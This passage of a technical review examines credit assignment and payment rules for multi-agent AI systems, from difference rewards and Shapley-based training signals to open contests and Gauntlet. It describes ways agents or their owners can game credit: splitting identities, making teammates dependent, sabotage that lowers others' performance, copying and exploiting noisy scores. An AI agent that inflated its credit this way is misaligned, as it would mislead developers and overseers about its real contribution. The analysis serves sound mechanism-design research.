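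Free accounts are another gap, which Ghosh and colleagues leave to future work. According to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, more than half of all users pay nothing and hear advertisements instead, although paying subscribers bring in almost 90% of the revenue. Dividing each listener's revenue separately would not be enough for free accounts, because a bot's owner pays no fee and the advertisements played to the bot still bring in money.

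## Credit among cooperating AI agents

In many teams of AI agents, one developer builds and trains every agent, and an agent's credit is only a number used to adjust its behaviour. Nobody is paid according to that credit, so nobody gains by adding extra agents. This differs from streaming services, which divide money among strangers, so a fraudster can gain by adding names to the list. In other teams, the agents belong to different owners, who divide a customer's payment. Developers use much the same formulas for both kinds of team, and extra agents distort the credit in both.

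### One reward for the whole team

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A team usually receives one reward for its joint result. If the developer gives every agent that reward, an agent that did nothing learns as much from a success as the agent that did the work.

Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards, from about 2001, were an early remedy. Agent i's credit is

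$$D_i=G(a)-G(a_{-i},c_i),$$

where G is the team's reward, a is the list of everyone's actions, and c_i is a default action, such as doing nothing, that replaces agent i's own. With that default, the credit is leave-one-out. Leave-one-out can promise owners several times what a job is worth, but a training signal doesn't have to fit a budget. It also has a useful property. The second term doesn't depend on what agent i did, so if the others' actions stay fixed, any action that raises the agent's credit raises the team's reward by the same amount.

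The second term requires another run or a prediction. COMA, an algorithm from 2018, predicts it with a critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward from the situation s and everyone's actions:

$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid s_i)\,Q\bigl(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\bigr).$$

Q is the critic's estimate, and π_i is the probability that agent i, which sees only s_i, would choose a_i′. The agent's credit is how much better its action was than its average behaviour, with the other agents' actions unchanged.

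The Shapley value also counts what an agent adds to smaller teams. SQDDPG, the 2020 algorithm mentioned earlier, trained each agent on its Shapley credit alone. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, argue that this makes training unstable, because an agent whose contribution the algorithm underestimates can go without enough reward for a long time. Their method, HIS, divides half of the value equally and the other half by Shapley value, like a salary with a bonus:

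$$x_i=\frac{v(N)}{2n}+\frac{\phi_i}{2}.$$

HIS needs no extra runs. It values a smaller team by blanking out the missing agents' actions and using the critic's estimate. It samples only two teams per agent in tasks with robot hands and three in a set of simple simulated games. But the critic learns only from steps in which every agent acts, so its estimates for smaller teams are extrapolations.

HIS did best on all 21 simulated tasks in the comparison. In some of them, each joint of a robot is a separate agent, which makes individual contributions hard to isolate. On three tasks, Ding and colleagues also tried giving every agent the same signal and giving each agent only its Shapley credit. Both did worse than HIS, which mixes the two.

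They also state that, in convex games, no group of agents could earn more by leaving than it receives under this division. That is not true in general. Suppose agent 1 produces 10 alone and agent 2 adds nothing. Agent 1 receives 2.5 from the equal split and 5 from half its Shapley value, for a total of 7.5, so it would do better alone. The proof mistakenly gives each group an equal share of the group's own value instead of the whole team's. Trained agents can't leave, so the error does little harm in training. Both the error and the equal split would matter if a platform used the rule to pay owners. If two owners each add 1/2 to a job worth 1 and one of them registers an extra agent that does nothing, that owner's total rises from 1/2 to 7/12. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the idle agent would earn nothing.

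### Credit for teams of language models

A team of language models often has a planner, which breaks a question into subtasks, and workers, which search the web or run code. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a training signal for each message such a team produces. An evaluator scores the final result between 0 and 1. If the team succeeds, each agent receives its Shapley value φ_i, which the method then divides among the agent's k_i messages:

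$$r_{i,t}=\phi_i\Bigl(\frac{1}{k_i}+\lambda\,(s_{i,t}-\bar s_i)\Bigr).$$

A judge, which can be another language model, labels each message +1 if it advanced what the agent contributed, −1 if it worked against it, and 0 if it did neither. The agent's credit, φ_i, is then divided among its messages according to how each message's label s compares with the agent's average label s̄_i. A constant λ, at most 1/2, sets how much the labels matter. If an agent with a credit of 0.6 sends one helpful message and two neutral ones, and λ is 1/2, the helpful message receives 0.4 and the others 0.1 each. The rewards always add up to φ_i, so an agent can't raise its total by breaking one message into several.

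When the team fails, there is no credit to divide. Instead, the method looks for the first message that put the run off track and trains the model to prefer a better alternative. Later messages that tried to repair the damage can still count as good. The method uses binary search, which needs about six checks for a run of 64 messages. But binary search is sure to find the first error only if the run looks broken at every later point, and a successful repair would violate that condition.

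Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by sampling the orders in which agents could join a team. With only a few agents, this doesn't reduce the number of runs. Five agents can form only 32 teams, so an exact calculation needs 32 runs, while 20 sampled orders can need up to 100. Yang and colleagues present a theoretical framework and leave experiments to later work.

SHARP, the system in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, does have experiments. Its full name refers to Shapley credit, but a worker's credit is leave-one-out:

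$$\text{credit}_m=R(\tau)-R(\tau^{\setminus m}).$$

Worker m's credit is R(τ) − R(τ∖m), where R is 1 if the team's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and τ∖m is the run τ with worker m masked. The credit is therefore 1, 0 or −1. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. Each agent's training reward is the sum of 0.9 times the team's result, 0.9 times the agent's credit and 0.1 times a score for valid tool use. One model plays every role under different instructions, so all these rewards adjust the same weights.

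A model with 8 billion parameters, trained with SHARP on 5,975 multi-step questions, scored 50.76% on 200 other questions, compared with 47.00% without the credit term, a gain of seven or eight questions. Giving credit only to the planner raised accuracy to 47.60%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.00%, so most of the gain came from using both. On three benchmarks that supplied no training questions, SHARP beat the strongest rival by 0.81, 1.03 and 0.19 points.

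The extra runs nearly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. Exact Shapley values would have taken even longer, because they require evaluating all 32 subsets of a five-worker team, while leave-one-out needs only six runs. But the trained team used fewer tokens, about 8,300 per question instead of 9,100.

### Agents that do the same work

A developer may well create agents whose abilities overlap, even though nobody invents identities in these systems. The table shows the signal each agent receives when a team of three succeeds at a task worth 1. For SHARP, the agents are workers, and the figures exclude the small reward for tool use.

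| Rule | Any one agent is enough | All three are needed | Only A is needed: A | B and C, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| HIS division | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| SHARP | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When any one of three agents can complete the task alone, difference rewards give all three nothing. If effort carries even a small penalty, all three may learn to stop working. SHARP avoids this because its workers are still rewarded for the team's result.

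Yang and colleagues argue that under the Shapley value an agent that duplicates a colleague's work earns "near-zero marginal credit". This is true of leave-one-out credit but not of the Shapley value. Suppose B can do a task worth 1 by itself and A adds nothing, so B's credit is 1 and A's is 0. If A then learns to do the same task, each receives 1/2, though the team's reward is still 1. With difference rewards, an agent's actions can raise its own reward only by raising the team's. Shapley credit lacks this property because part of it depends on what an agent could do in teams that never actually work together. Training on it can therefore teach agents to do each other's jobs. A developer might welcome a spare agent, but each one adds running costs that the team's reward may not reflect.

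In SHARP's measurements after training, removing a worker turned a right answer into a wrong one in 12.96% of cases and a wrong answer into a right one in 4.40%. In the other 82.6%, removing the worker did not change whether the answer was right, so its leave-one-out credit was zero. SHARP concludes that much of the work may be redundant or neutral. Leave-one-out can't distinguish redundant work from neutral work, because a worker whose answer another worker also found scores the same as one that found nothing.

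The planner's credit has the same problem. If it gives two workers different subtasks that are both essential, each worker's credit is 1 and so is the average. If it asks both to answer the same question so that it can compare their answers, each worker's credit is usually 0. The rule therefore discourages the planner from assigning the same question to two workers as a check.

An agent can also receive negative credit that it doesn't deserve. One of SHARP's test questions asks which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't yet exist. When the worker's report was masked, the planner reasoned towards the Democratic-Republicans, a party that formed later. SHARP presents the worker as an example of a harmful agent because the team scored higher without it. That credit depended on an answer key based on the question's false premise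 that formal parties existed in 1781.

### Making the team dependent

An agent can also raise its credit without helping, by making the rest of the team perform worse in its absence. Yang and colleagues use the term "credit hoarding" for the risk that one agent will dominate the work and suppress the others. They argue that the Shapley value doesn't reward sabotage because sabotage reduces the team's total output. But sabotage that affects only teams without the saboteur leaves that total unchanged. For example, if B could do a task alone until A made B dependent on it, the two together still produce 1. A's credit rises from 0 to 1/2 under the Shapley value and from 0 to 1 under leave-one-out.

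Whether an agent can do this within a single run depends on how the developer reconstructs the run without it. Suppose A and B can both look up a figure, but A announces at the start that it will do so, and B leaves the task to A. If the developer reruns the work without A, B looks up the figure, the team succeeds, and A's credit under leave-one-out is 0. If the developer instead deletes only A's answer from the record, nobody has the figure, the team fails, and A's credit is 1.

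Yang and colleagues would prevent this by replaying the record up to the missing agent's first message and then letting the others continue without it. SHARP instead masks the worker and keeps the other agents' interactions. In one of its published examples, the question was what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. With a worker's search result, the planner correctly answered 92%. With the result masked, the planner noted that the tool's response was missing and answered 85% from memory. It didn't send out another worker, although another copy of the same model could have run the same search. The worker's credit of 1 therefore measured the damage from a gap in the record, which is greater than the damage from having one fewer worker.

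Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid rerunning the agents. A language model reads the record of one run and traces each scored part of the final answer back to the statements it came from. The method then lists the smallest sets of agents whose statements are enough to support the answer and computes Shapley values from those sets. In a medical question-answering test with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than trying every team, the same saving as running one team instead of all seven. The two methods ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.814.

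In an example from Jiang and colleagues, agent B finds a piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer from B's original. The record could be read as showing that B and E are enough, or that B, C and E are. The method drops the second set because it contains the first, so C gets no credit and B and E get 1/2 each, which is a sensible way to treat a paraphrase. But if E had read only C's version, all three would have been necessary and each would have received 1/3. C can therefore earn credit just by passing B's evidence to E. Jiang and colleagues can't detect this from the record alone, because it doesn't show whether E could have read the original.

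Reruns don't solve the problem over a whole course of training. If A always looks up the figures, B gets no practice and may lose the ability to do it. A rerun without A then fails, so A's credit rises without any agent having to plan it, even though the team is no better.

SHARP's figures are consistent with some growth in dependence, but they don't establish it. The share of workers whose removal spoils the answer rose from 11.03% to 12.96% with training, and either better delegation or greater dependence would produce that increase. Better delegation is the likelier explanation because accuracy also rose and the team used fewer tokens. A direct test would compare how well the team performs without a given worker before and after training. If the full team improves while the reduced team gets worse, some of the extra credit comes from dependence.

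### Three agents with three owners

When credit determines payment, an agent's owner has a reason to look for these weaknesses. Suppose three firms run a search agent, a coding agent and a testing agent, and a customer pays $90 for a job that needs all three. Under the Shapley value, each firm receives $30. The third firm then registers its testing agent as two agents, one that writes the tests and one that runs them. The job now needs four agents, and each receives $22.50. The third firm's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2, or $45, which matches the manipulation gain of 1.5 from the earlier split formula. The other two firms each lose $7.50 for the same work.

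This kind of splitting is easier for an agent's owner than for a data supplier, because a second agent can be the same model with different instructions, as SHARP's planner and workers are. Dividing a task among specialised agents is also common practice, so the split doesn't look suspicious.

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets self-interested agents negotiate payments with one another. In its simplest test, one agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. Neither will act without an agreement. Together they gain 9, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5, and the agent at the door should pay the other 5.5. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others and offers or requests a payment. Afterwards, it estimates its own contribution and negotiates a final division.

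The formula printed for that last step gives the leave-one-out value, not the Shapley value, because it multiplies every Shapley weight by the same number, the agent's marginal contribution to the full team, and the weights add up to 1. In the lever game, each agent would claim the whole 9. The agents would have to settle these conflicting claims by bargaining, and an agent that estimates its own contribution has an incentive to overestimate it.

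Hua and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the lever game, agents without negotiation always failed, and ordinary negotiation worked only occasionally. With the full method, agents cooperated and divided the reward in shares close to their true contributions. In a game where four heroes fight a monster, a hero earns 2 points for an attack and only 0.5 for a supporting move. Agents using the full method shared the less rewarding work of drawing the monster's attacks, whereas agents that only negotiated neglected it. In the third setting, six software roles built two small programs, and the researchers compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. Most roles came within six percentage points of the benchmark. The largest exception was the first project's chief technology officer, who received 25% against a benchmark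 of 5.0–11.7%.

All three settings fix the list of agents in advance and treat each agent as a separate party, so they don't cover cases where an owner adds an agent. In the lever game, if the lever job required one agent to fetch a key and another to pull the lever, the owner of both agents would receive 6 of the 9 instead of 4.5.

### A payment rule for an open network

An open network lets owners add agents freely. Jose (2026), in *SwarmHarness*, proposes one through which people would lend idle computers to each other's AI agents and earn credits to spend on other people's machines. Each machine that joins is a node, and it creates its own identity in the form of a cryptographic key. When several nodes work on a task, the network estimates their Shapley values from sampled arrival orders, sets negative values to zero, and scales the rest to the credits C that the customer has offered:

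$$\text{pay}_i=C\,\frac{\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\phi_j,0)}.$$

If no value is positive, the nodes share the credits equally.

The rule always pays out the full amount and treats identical nodes alike, so in the three-firm job the third firm would again raise its share from 1/3 to 1/2. Setting negative values to zero gives owners another way to gain by splitting a node. Suppose an owner's node does one part of a job that adds 0.6 and another part that does 0.2 of damage, and a rival's node adds 0.6. The job is worth 1, so the owner gets 40% of the credits. If the owner moves the harmful part to a second node, the scores are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6. The rule replaces the negative score with 0, and the owner receives half. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the owner would gain nothing from this split, because the contributions simply add up.

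With four indispensable nodes, each node completes the job in a quarter of the orders, and the typical error after 100 sampled orders is about 4 percentage points on a share of 25%. Cutting it to 1 point would take nearly 1,900 orders, although Jose states that 100 bring the error below 1%. Sampling errors even out over many tasks, but noise in measuring the quality of a result doesn't once the rule has removed the negative scores. A useless node whose scores vary slightly above and below zero keeps only the positive ones, so on average it earns something.

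The network also can't practically rerun a task for every group of nodes, so Jose would estimate quality from proxies. When nodes work one after another, the proxy for a node's contribution is its share of the processing time, so a node could raise its pay by working slowly.

Jose plans defences against false identities. A new node must solve a small computational puzzle, and it can't spend its starting credits until it has completed a task and the customer has signed for it. It also starts with a trust score of 0, and the network sends more tasks to nodes with higher trust. These measures make it harder to collect free credits with throwaway identities. But an owner has to meet these requirements only once per identity, whereas a split like the third firm's brings in extra money on every job.

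The trust score may even help an owner who splits a job between two nodes. After each task, any node with positive credit moves towards full trust by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance, whether it earned 1% or 99% of the credits, so both nodes build up trust. An owner can also act as a customer, submit tasks to its own nodes and sign for the results. The owner gets the credits back and the nodes' trust rises, though the tasks use some computing. Because the owner controls both the nodes and the customer, it doesn't have to compromise either, as Jose argues such collusion would require.

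SwarmHarness is a design, and Jose plans to release an implementation. It assumes that owners are self-interested but won't deliberately return wrong results. It has not yet been tested in experiments, so only argument supports the strength of these defences.

### Choosing agents by what they add

Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, starts from a different problem, which is that many systems call more agents than a task needs. The value of a team C is its result minus the cost c_i of running each member:

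$$U(C)=V(C)-\sum_{i\in C}c_i.$$

Because the costs add up, an agent's Shapley value in this game is its share of V minus its own cost. Since each identity has a cost, this could discourage false ones. In the three-firm job, with a total value of 1 and a cost of c per identity, the third firm earns 1/3 − c with one identity and 1/2 − 2c with two, so splitting pays only if c is below 1/6. At c = 0.05, the value in Eslami's simulation, splitting would raise the firm's net credit from 0.28 to 0.40. If c reflects the computing each agent uses, two agents that divide the same work might use no more than one would, and the cost would no longer deter splitting.

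A router builds the team one agent at a time, adding the agent that raises V the most and stopping when the increase no longer exceeds the agent's cost. This works well when skills overlap. If every part is necessary, as in the three-firm job, the first agent adds nothing alone, so the router would call no agents. If several identical agents could each do a job, the router would call only one. If it breaks ties at random, an owner could win the job more often by listing extra copies of its agent, as a seller could by copying data when a platform chose which seller's data to use.

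Eslami tested the router on 500 artificial tasks with eight simulated agents, each with its own skills and costs. None of the agents acted strategically. The router reached 99.5% of the best possible value using about two agents per task, while calling all eight reached 38.8%. The router's result fell to as low as 66% when skills didn't overlap in the way the theory assumes or when its estimates were noisy.

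Eslami's second suggestion for choosing agents during a task is to predict each agent's Shapley value and contact the agent with a probability that rises with the prediction. An agent with a predicted value of 0 is contacted with probability 1/2. If an owner listed ten useless agents, each with a predicted value of −0.05, the logistic function that Eslami gives as an example would lead the system to contact nearly five of them on average. They would earn no credit but would waste the customer's money and time.

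Eslami warns that owners might exaggerate their agents' confidence to win work, send unnecessary messages to look useful, or withhold information. One possible remedy is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a family of payment rules from auction theory under which participants do best by reporting honestly. Eslami leaves open whether anything similar would work with estimated Shapley values, and notes that the mechanism's payments don't generally balance the budget. The honesty guarantee also covers only what participants report when the list of names is fixed. In the three-firm job, the team would lose the whole value of 1 without any one identity, so the mechanism would let each identity gain 1, and a firm with two identities would gain 2.

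Eslami also leaves open whether the core, the set of divisions that no group would want to leave, is empty when skills overlap. It is empty, because a division in the core must give each agent at least its value alone, and with overlapping skills those amounts add up to more than the team produces. For example, two identical agents that produce 1 whether they work alone or together would each need to receive 1. All the agents can be satisfied only if their contributions simply add up.

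### Paying the agent before you

A payment rule can assign credit without an estimate of what would have happened without each agent. In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and whoever is acting when a reward arrives keeps it. If three agents bid 2, 3 and 5 in turn and the last one earns a reward of 10, their profits are 1, 2 and 5. An agent can therefore profit by leaving the task in a state that another agent will pay more to take over.

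An owner gains nothing here by splitting consecutive steps among several identities. Payments between an owner's identities always cancel, so its total depends only on the bid it pays at the start, the bid it receives at the end, and any rewards in between. If the first two agents belong to one owner, the payment of 3 between them cancels, and the owner earns 5 − 2 = 3, the same as a single agent that bid 2 and did both steps. Every agent also pays a regular rent, so each extra identity adds to the owner's costs.

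Other parts of the design would be risky if outsiders owned the agents. New agents start with some money, and an agent whose balance falls below zero is removed, so an owner could run up losses under one name and start again under another. A new agent also bids slightly more than all its rivals the first time it is eligible, so an owner could get a guaranteed turn for each name it uses. Qi and colleagues guarantee the first turn deliberately, because their system creates all the agents itself and uses that turn to test each one. On a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of their market of specialised agents rose from 15.9% to 57.0%. A single agent running the same model without the specialised agents' restrictions reached 51.9%.

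## Open contests that pay for measured progress

In a newer kind of contest, outsiders own the agents. A sponsor posts a problem and a program that scores solutions. Anyone may submit an improvement to the best solution so far, written by hand or by an AI agent. If it scores higher, it becomes public at once and everyone builds on it. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to shrink a quantum circuit for attacking the cryptography that Bitcoin uses. More than 100 participants cut the circuit's resource use by 86% through more than 400 accepted submissions.

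*Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies how such a contest should pay in the hardest case, where new identities are free, every accepted solution is public, and nobody judges what a submission is worth or whose work it used.

### Prizes that reward extra names

Suppose Carol raises the best score from 0 to 4, and Alice then raises it to 14 in two steps of 5. The table shows what each is paid under four payment rules, including when Alice submits her steps under two names or splits one step in two.

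| Payment rule | Alice, honest | Carol | Alice's trick | Alice's new pay | Carol's new pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 for the largest total gain, $400 for the next | $600 | $400 | Two names | $1,000 | $0 |
| $600 shared equally by everyone who gained at least 3 | $300 | $300 | Two names | $400 | $200 |
| $100 per point plus $50 per step | $1,100 | $450 | One step cut in two | $1,150 | $450 |
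| $100 per point | $1,000 | $400 | Either | $1,000 | $400 |

A single prize for the final leader resists both of Alice's tricks but rewards copying. If a copier takes Alice's solution and raises the score by 0.01, the copier wins the whole prize. If the contest instead pays $100 per point of improvement, the copier earns $1 and Alice keeps her $1,000.

The Quantum Safe Bitcoin challenge, a 2026 contest to speed up a defence against quantum attacks, offered $20,000. It gave prizes to the top three solvers in week 1 and again in weeks 2–3, and $6,000 to be shared by everyone who had improved the best solution by at least 3%. Zanolini and Le applied this schedule to the record of one of the contest's two tracks, which had 44 accepted steps by 27 solvers. The leader of weeks 2–3 would have won $6,000. By splitting the same steps between two identities, that solver would also have won the $3,600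 second prize, for a total of $9,600 and a manipulation gain of 1.6. Two solvers who instead pooled their steps under one name could have gained up to $3,286 between them.

Nobody has accused the solvers of doing any of this. The schedule would have allowed the $9,600 on one track, but nobody could have collected it, because the published ranking combines both tracks and the same solver came second on it.

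### Paying for the rise

The last row of the table is the simplest case of what Zanolini and Le call the per-step rule. Before the contest starts, the sponsor publishes a price curve Φ, which never falls as the score rises. A step that raises the best score from a to b earns

$$\Phi(b)-\Phi(a).$$

If an owner cuts the step at some score m in between, the two parts earn

$$[\Phi(m)-\Phi(a)]+[\Phi(b)-\Phi(m)]=\Phi(b)-\Phi(a).$$

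An improvement from a to b earns Φ(b) − Φ(a). Splitting it at an intermediate score m, or merging two consecutive steps, leaves the total payment unchanged because Φ(m) cancels. Using extra identities doesn't change the total either, because the payment depends only on the two scores. Later submissions can't alter a or b, so an owner keeps what it has earned. In total, the sponsor pays Φ at the final score minus Φ at the starting score, and can stay within a budget by choosing a curve Φ that rises by no more than the budget.

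No other rule that pays for each step based on its two scores has these properties. Let r(a, b) be the payment for a step from score a to score b. If owners can never earn more by cutting or merging steps, then r(a, b) must equal r(a, m) + r(m, b) for every m between a and b. Let Φ(x) be the payment for a single step from the starting score to x. Cutting a step from the start to b at a gives Φ(b) = Φ(a) + r(a, b), so r(a, b) = Φ(b) − Φ(a), which is the per-step rule. By contrast, a rule that pays the square of the gain would lead owners to merge steps, because it pays 100 for one step of 10 and only 10 for ten steps of 1. The argument assumes that owners can stop at any score they like. They can do so when the score is a mathematical bound, because they can state a weaker bound than the one they have proved.

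The rule pays out the whole value of the progress and still resists extra identities because it gives up symmetry, using only the order in which contributions arrived. If two people independently find the same improvement, the one who submits first gets the full payment. The scoreboard records that order automatically, whereas a data market has to reconstruct it from provenance. A thief could still be paid for an author's work if pending submissions are visible and the contest processes the stolen copy first.

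The idea of paying for measured progress comes from prediction markets. *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems* (Abernethy and Frongillo, 2011) proposed it as an alternative to contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in film recommendations and nothing for a smaller one. In this design, participants deposit enough money to cover a loss, then bet on changes to a public model. When the contest closes, the sponsor reveals the test data, and each participant gains or loses money according to how much their change reduced or increased the error.

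The price curve still determines who earns the most. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors have cut the time needed to train a small language model from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds in 91 steps. The speedrun has no documented payment rule. If it paid a fixed price per second saved, the contributors behind the first ten steps would collect 85% of the budget. If it paid equal amounts for equal percentage improvements, which is equally safe from manipulation, they would collect 43%.

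### Paying for earlier work that others named

The per-step rule pays nothing for making later progress possible. Suppose a change c raises the score by 1. Three other people then each make a change that raises it by 4 but would have raised it by only 1 without c. Of these 12 later points, 9 depend on c. At $100 per point, c's owner gets $100 and the others get $400 each.

Zanolini and Le prove that a contest can't reward earlier work by relying on people to name what they used, if lying is free. Someone who honestly credits a stranger's step leaves the same record as someone who falsely credits a step from their own second account, so the contest must pay both the same way. To avoid penalizing honest credit, it can't lower the pay of the person who names a step. To avoid making false credit profitable, it can't raise the combined pay of the two accounts. It therefore can't raise the pay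 for the named step.

When lying costs money, the most a rule can pay for being named as a source, without making lying profitable, is the cost of hiding a real source plus the cost of naming a false one. If hiding a source carries an expected penalty of $30 and a false claim forfeits a $20 deposit, the limit is $50. But someone must establish who built on what before either penalty can be imposed, and these contests have no such judge.

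### A royalty on measured interactions

The contest's scoring program can measure some of the dependence between changes without asking anyone. If a best solution contains two changes, c and d, the program can score it with both, with each alone and with neither. If c alone adds 1 point, d alone adds 1, and together they add 5, their interaction is 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 points, the part that neither would have produced without the other.

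The owner of the later change pays the owner of the earlier one a royalty on this interaction. At $100 per point and a rate of one half, the royalty is ½ × 3 × $100 = $150. In the example with three followers, each follower would pay $150 and keep $250, and c's owner would receive $550. The sponsor would still pay $1,300 in total.

Followers pay the royalty because an owner could manufacture interactions to collect it if the sponsor paid. If an owner splits a change worth 6 points into two halves that add 1 point each alone and 6 together, the interaction is 4 points. A sponsor paying the royalty would owe an extra $200 for work the owner had only rearranged. When the follower pays, the money moves between the owner's own accounts.

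The reason for choosing one half is that contestants can exploit the per-step rule by splitting a change and timing the parts. Under that rule, whoever submits later gets the full gain or loss from each interaction between two changes. Suppose Alice's change adds 5 points by itself, but combining it with Bob's change loses 3 points and combining it with Carol's gains 2. Bob submits before Carol. Alice earns 5 points if she submits her whole change before both of them, and less if she submits it later. But if she submits the clashing part before Bob and the helpful part after Carol, Bob bears the loss of 3, she collects the gain of 2, and she earns 7 points.

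With a royalty, the later owner pays the earlier one φ(h) for an interaction of size h, so the earlier owner ends up with φ(h) and the later one with h − φ(h). Timing stops mattering exactly when these are equal, that is, when φ(h) = h/2. Cutting also stops mattering under this royalty, because the parts' interactions with any other change add up to the whole's, so their halves add up to half of the whole's. Alice earns 5 − 1.5 + 1 = 4.5 points however she cuts and times her changes. Zanolini and Le prove that any other royalty of this kind leaves a profitable way to cut and time a change.

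This royalty pays each owner the sum of the Shapley values of its changes, because the Shapley value, like the royalty, splits each pair's interaction equally. The players are changes instead of accounts, so an owner gains nothing by using extra names. The same was true when Yokoo and colleagues paid for skills and Lee and colleagues paid for records.

The theorem assumes that changes interact only in pairs. When they don't, an owner can profit greatly by splitting a change into parts. Suppose c and d add almost nothing alone and 1 point together, so that their owners get $50 each. If c's owner splits c into two parts and d needs both, removing either part destroys the whole gain, so each part has a measured interaction of 1 point with d. The owner of d then owes $50 for each part and keeps nothing.

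### What the royalty costs

Unlike the per-step rule, the half royalty can take back money that people have already earned. Suppose Alice's change adds 4 points and earns her $400. Bob's later change would add 5 points alone but adds only 3 beside hers, because both fix the same inefficiency. The interaction is −2, and Alice bears half of it, so she owes Bob $100. Since new identities are free, she could keep the money and abandon her account unless the sponsor holds a deposit. A royalty on positive interactions only would never take money back, but then some way of splitting a change and timing the pieces would earn more. No royalty of this kind avoids both problems.

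Copying is more damaging. Suppose c is worth 4 points, and a follower adds a change worth 2 together with a renamed copy of c. The full solution scores 6. It still scores 6 without c, because the copy does the same job, and it scores 4 without the follower's bundle. The measured interaction is 6 − 6 − 4 = −4. Under the half royalty, c's owner loses half its pay to the follower, who gets $400 for adding 2 points. With a royalty on positive interactions only, c's owner keeps its full $400, but the copy also hides any real dependence of the follower's change on c, so the follower never pays for it.

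The royalty also needs a solution that still runs after someone removes a change. Zanolini and Le tested this on better.codes, a contest in which solvers improve mathematical bounds and a computer checks the proofs. They were able to test 24 pairs of consecutive submissions by different solvers in which the later proof used definitions or lemmas from the earlier one. All 24 later proofs compiled as submitted, but with the earlier solver's contributions deleted, 22 failed to compile and 2 ran past the one-hour limit.

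These failures don't establish how much the earlier work was worth. In one pair, the deleted material was an alias and a three-line lemma that the later solver could easily have rewritten. In 13 of the 21 pairs where the deletion accounted for every error, the only parts that broke were ones the later solver had inherited unchanged from the earlier one. A sponsor could treat a failed build as total dependence and charge a royalty on the later step's whole gain. At a royalty rate of one half, this would move only 3.5% of the budget on the contest's largest leaderboard. A solver could also avoid the royalty by rewriting the borrowed lemmas under new names.

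### Scores that depend on luck

A proof checker always gives the same verdict, but a trained model's score varies from run to run. Zanolini and Le tested a check that compared one training run of the changed code with one run of the original. They submitted the same change 20 times, and all it did was rename a variable. The check accepted it 8 times and would have paid $8,480, at $100 for each improvement of a thousandth of a bit per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

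They prove that a better check can't completely prevent payment for useless changes. If errors follow a normal distribution, a useless change can produce any set of scores that a useful one can. So a rule that sometimes pays for real improvements and never takes money back will also pay something, on average, for useless changes.

They propose charging a fee for every submission, at least as large as what an attempt earns through luck, and basing payment on fresh runs instead of the ones that led to acceptance. The fee is somewhat like the compulsory model purchase in Ohrimenko and colleagues' data market, but it applies to each attempt instead of each account. They simulated a contest with a $20,000 budget and a cheat who submitted 100 useless copies of the best solution.

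| Payment based on | Fee | Cheat's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| The runs that led to acceptance | None | $16,707 |
| Fresh runs | None | $6,172 |
| Fresh runs | $61.78 | −$5 |

Honest participants each paid about $124 in fees out of an average payment of $1,005. The fee has to be set according to how noisy the runs are, which depends on the submitter's code. When the useless submissions were twice as noisy as planned, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee. Even without a cheat, payments exceeded the budget plus fees in 35% of simulated contests. The fee would have to be about twice as high to deter people from splitting one change into many, each with its own chance of a lucky score.

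A submission fee can't stop participants from searching for favorable test inputs before they submit. In ECDSA.Fail, the test inputs depended on the submitted file, so participants could change them by altering a number that had no effect on the circuit. Of 400 accepted submissions, 19 changed only that number. Drawing the test inputs after each submission arrives, from randomness the submitter can't influence, would prevent this kind of search.

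### Gauntlet, a system already in use

Gauntlet pays strangers to train a language model together over the internet. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose participants earn tokens for AI work. Anyone can join without approval, as in SwarmHarness, but Gauntlet has paid real participants.

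In each round, participants train the current model on their own hardware and publish their updates. A validator applies a sample of the updates, one at a time, to the same starting model and measures how much each reduces the error on random text. These measurements vary a lot between rounds, so the validator only ranks the updates and keeps a running rating of each participant, like a chess rating.

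Because each update starts from the same model, two identical updates receive the same score. Under the per-step rule, the second would have started from a model that already included the first, and would probably have earned little. Gauntlet therefore needs a separate defence against people who republish a rival's update or submit the same update from several accounts. It assigns each account its own portion of the training text every round. The validator records +1 if the account's update helps more on that portion than on random text, and −1 if it doesn't. An account's score is its rating multiplied by the running average of these results. An honest account's average should settle above zero, while a copier's should be about zero because its update came from somebody else's text, so the copier should earn little.

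As described, this check shows that an update came from training on the assigned text, but not that each account did separate work. Someone with two accounts could train one update on the text assigned to both and submit it twice, and both accounts could pass. Lidin and colleagues simulated a participant who trained on twice as much text and another whose model had fallen out of sync. The first participant's rating rose and the second's dropped. They didn't simulate copying or duplicate accounts.

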